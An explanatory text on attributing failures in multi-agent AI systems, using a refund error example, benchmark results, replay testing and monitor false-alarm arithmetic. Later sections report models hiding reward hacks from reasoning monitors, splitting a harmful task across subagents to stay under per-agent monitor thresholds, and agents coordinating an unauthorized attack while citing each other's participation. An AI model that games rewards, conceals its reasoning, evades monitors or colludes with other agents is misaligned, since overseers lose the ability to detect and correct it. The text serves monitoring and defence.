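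*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) distinguishes among an error's origin, its activation, the first visible deviation, later symptoms and the final failure. For order 4417, the origin is the question that leaves out the lamp. The error becomes active when the policy subagent answers that question, although the answer looks normal. The first visible deviation is the assignment to refund the whole order, the call for €84 is a later symptom, and the overpayment is the final failure.

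*SIRCA* (2026) warns that changing steps to see whether the outcome improves often can't separate the origin of an error from the steps that only passed it on. For example, changing the payment call to €24 would fix this refund, but the orchestrator could write the same kind of summary for the next order.

Early errors are also harder for software to find. In TraceElephant's tests on Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and a fixed set of specialists, a language model located 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors came early, often in the orchestrator's planning.

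### Testing a suspected cause by replay

An inspector can test a suspected cause by replay, which means restoring the system to a saved point, changing one thing and letting the agents continue. For order 4417, the inspector could restore the run to just before the policy question, add the words "only the bulbs are broken, the lamp is fine", and see what the system pays.

One replay isn't enough, because the models may make different choices each time. The inspector also has to rerun the original version for comparison. Suppose the results are:

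| Version | Replays | Refunds of €24 |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 20 | 3 |
| Corrected question | 20 | 19 |

The correction raises the success rate from 15% to 95%, which is strong evidence that the wording of the question mattered. If the original question had led to the right refund in 18 of 20 replays, the €84 would have been mostly bad luck, and rewording the question would help little.

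The replay needs the same starting conditions as the original run. The order database must be as it was before the refund, or an agent may find the earlier payment and stop. The payment tool, however, must be a test version, or 40 replays could make 40 real payments. The inspector also needs the original model, which the provider may have retired.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that anyone who blames a failure on something earlier in a run should correct it and replay the run, rather than just imagine the result. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that the later steps adjust correctly, but in a real replay an agent might make a new mistake.

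Replay helped only a little in TraceElephant's tests. It raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%, and the share of correctly identified agents from 65.9% to 66.7%. Replay can show that a suspected step didn't cause the failure, but a person or program still has to pick the right step to test.

### How well software finds the cause

Software that searches traces for the cause of a failure has to identify both the agent and the step responsible, and the step is much harder to identify. Agent accuracy is the share of failures for which it names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it names the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is the coarser measure because an agent may act many times, so a prediction can name the right agent but the wrong step. In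 the refund, the orchestrator made four of the ten model requests, so picking a request at random would identify the right agent 40% of the time and the right step 10% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues started this line of research with the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A single program generated 126 of the systems and only Magentic-One was designed by hand, so they vary less than 127 separately designed systems would. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure. Language models then searched the logs for the mistake in three ways: reading everything at once, going step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain it. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step where the mistake occurred.

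Later results are much better, at least on their own tests.

| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025) | Best results with language models | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant (2026) | Language model that can search the full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant (2026) | The same, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TracerTraj (2026 result) | ASCon, a model trained for this purpose | 81.0% | 63.3% |

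In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model to treat the steps before and after a suspected error separately. The earlier steps help show whether the suspected step was abnormal, and the later ones show its effects. The model's step accuracy was highest on mathematics (74.6%) and lowest on code (52.8%).

*RecordRoute* (2026) notes that these benchmarks differ in what the software can see and how they score its answers, so the table doesn't show that ASCon is twice as good as the method tested on TraceElephant. A fairer comparison is with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model without special training for the task, which found the right agent in 54.3% of cases and the right step in 32.7% on TracerTraj. This suggests that ASCon's training helps a lot. ASCon may still do worse on systems unlike those in its training data, although Jiang and colleagues found that adding it to general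 language models improved their results on unfamiliar data too.

A step accuracy of 30% is far better than chance. *ReCast* (2026) counts an average of 25 candidate steps in TraceElephant's multi-agent failures, so random guessing would find the right one only about 4% of the time. Attribution is much more accurate for single agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, because methods already get nearly all of them right.

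People also sometimes disagree about which agent or step caused a failure. The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. For TraceElephant, the experts' initial agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the software's "wrong" answers may therefore be defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for this by accepting several steps that contributed to a failure, not just one.

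The shop could use such software to decide which steps to read and replay first, but it shouldn't redesign an agent just because the software attributed a failure to it. If late errors are easier to find, monthly totals will tend to attribute too many failures to the payment subagent and too few to the orchestrator.

### What a monitor can read

Tracing a failure starts once someone knows that the run has failed. A monitor is a program or model that checks for problems before or after an action runs, and it can read three kinds of text.

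| Text | What it might reveal in order 4417 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and results | A payment for the whole order | Why the agent chose that amount |
| Messages between agents | The lamp's condition disappears from the policy question | Decisions inside a single agent |
| Written reasoning | A note that everything arrived broken | Anything the model didn't write down |

Written reasoning can reveal an agent's plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* used a language model to check another model's reasoning during programming tasks for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. This could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The monitor could also be weaker than the model it watched, as when GPT-4o monitored o3-mini.

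That advantage depends on how developers train the model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

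The model used words related to shortcuts 61% less often, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of those 100 and 80 of the 126, so the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have concluded that the model was improving.

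In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning is the likely cause. This was one small run, and the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

Anthropic has also accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such training can hide misbehaviour, or make deliberate misbehaviour look like an accident. Later models could partly inherit the problem if developers train them on text from an affected model. A monitor for the refund system should therefore compare the reasoning with the calls and their results, and never treat a lack of suspicious reasoning as proof that a payment is right.

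### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of the shop's 10,000 monthly refunds are wrong. A monitor catches 80% of the wrong refunds and also flags 4% of the correct ones.

- Of 100 wrong refunds, it flags 80.
- Of 9,900 correct refunds, it flags 396.

Only 80 of the 476 alarms are real, or about one in six, even though the monitor judges most refunds correctly. In general, if a share $b$ of cases is bad, and the monitor flags a share $d$ of the bad cases and a share $f$ of the good ones, the probability that an alarm is real is

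$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.04} \approx 17\%.$$

At two minutes per alarm, an employee would spend about 16 hours a month reviewing them. That may be worthwhile for refunds, but the same monitor would be nearly useless for much rarer events. If an agent deliberately broke the rules in one run out of 10,000, the monitor would raise about 400 false alarms a month and, in most months, one real alarm. An employee who has dismissed 300 alarms in a row will probably not read the next one carefully.

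Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more errors. If the monitor flagged 0.4% of correct refunds instead of 4%, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught every wrong refund but still flagged 4% of the correct ones, only one in five alarms would be real.

The shop could also send every alarm to a second monitor with the same error rates. If the two monitors made independent mistakes, 64 real alarms and about 16 false ones would remain, so four out of five would be real, but the shop would miss 36 wrong refunds instead of 20. If the monitors shared some mistakes, as similar models tend to, more of the false alarms would remain.

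The number of false alarms also depends on what the monitor counts as one case. If it judges each of the ten model requests in a refund separately, and each has an independent 4% chance of a false alarm, about a third of correct refunds will trigger at least one.

### When each agent looks fine

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever an agent reads more than 100 customer records. An orchestrator starts 40 subagents, and each reads 25. Together they read 1,000 records without setting off the alarm. To detect this, the monitor has to total the reads across the whole trace. If someone spreads the work over several traces, the monitor also has to total the reads for each person who assigns tasks.

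Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that monitorability, like corrigibility, doesn't necessarily carry over from the members of a group to the group itself. An inspector may understand what each agent is doing without understanding what the group is doing. A group can also have dangerous abilities that none of its members has alone. He cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring agents one by one fails when someone divides a harmful task among them. As of August 2026, every monitoring method he knew to be in use monitored agents one by one.

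Agents may also influence one another. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents in a security evaluation coordinated an unauthorized attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Some gave the other agents' participation as a reason to continue.

Bad behaviour can spread through messages, or many agents can pick it up from something they all read, such as a shared code repository. Monitors therefore have to be ready for many agents misbehaving at once. If 100 agents each misbehave on 1% of days, independently of one another, about one misbehaves on an average day. If a shared document causes them all to misbehave at the same time, the same 1% rate could mean 99 days with no incidents and then 100 incidents in one day. Reviewers who can handle five cases a day would easily keep up with the independent incidents but would be overwhelmed by 100 at once.

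If the monitor runs on the same model as the agents, the shared document might affect it too. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors always use a different model, preferably from a different family. But he doesn't think adding a monitor to training will solve the problem. If bad behaviour still earns a high reward, the agents may learn to hide it, much as the Gemini model learned not to mention its shortcuts.

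Tests before release provide little protection against harmful group behaviour, because most examine one agent at a time. Anderson found only one multi-agent test in the safety documents that developers publish with their models, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

In the lamp shop, a single €84 refund for a whole order wouldn't look unusual, and its trace contains an assignment and a policy answer that support it. But suppose the shop normally refunds three whole orders a day and then refunds 30 in one afternoon. An inspector who counted refunds across all traces would notice the change, and could compare the 30 traces to find the first step they have in common.
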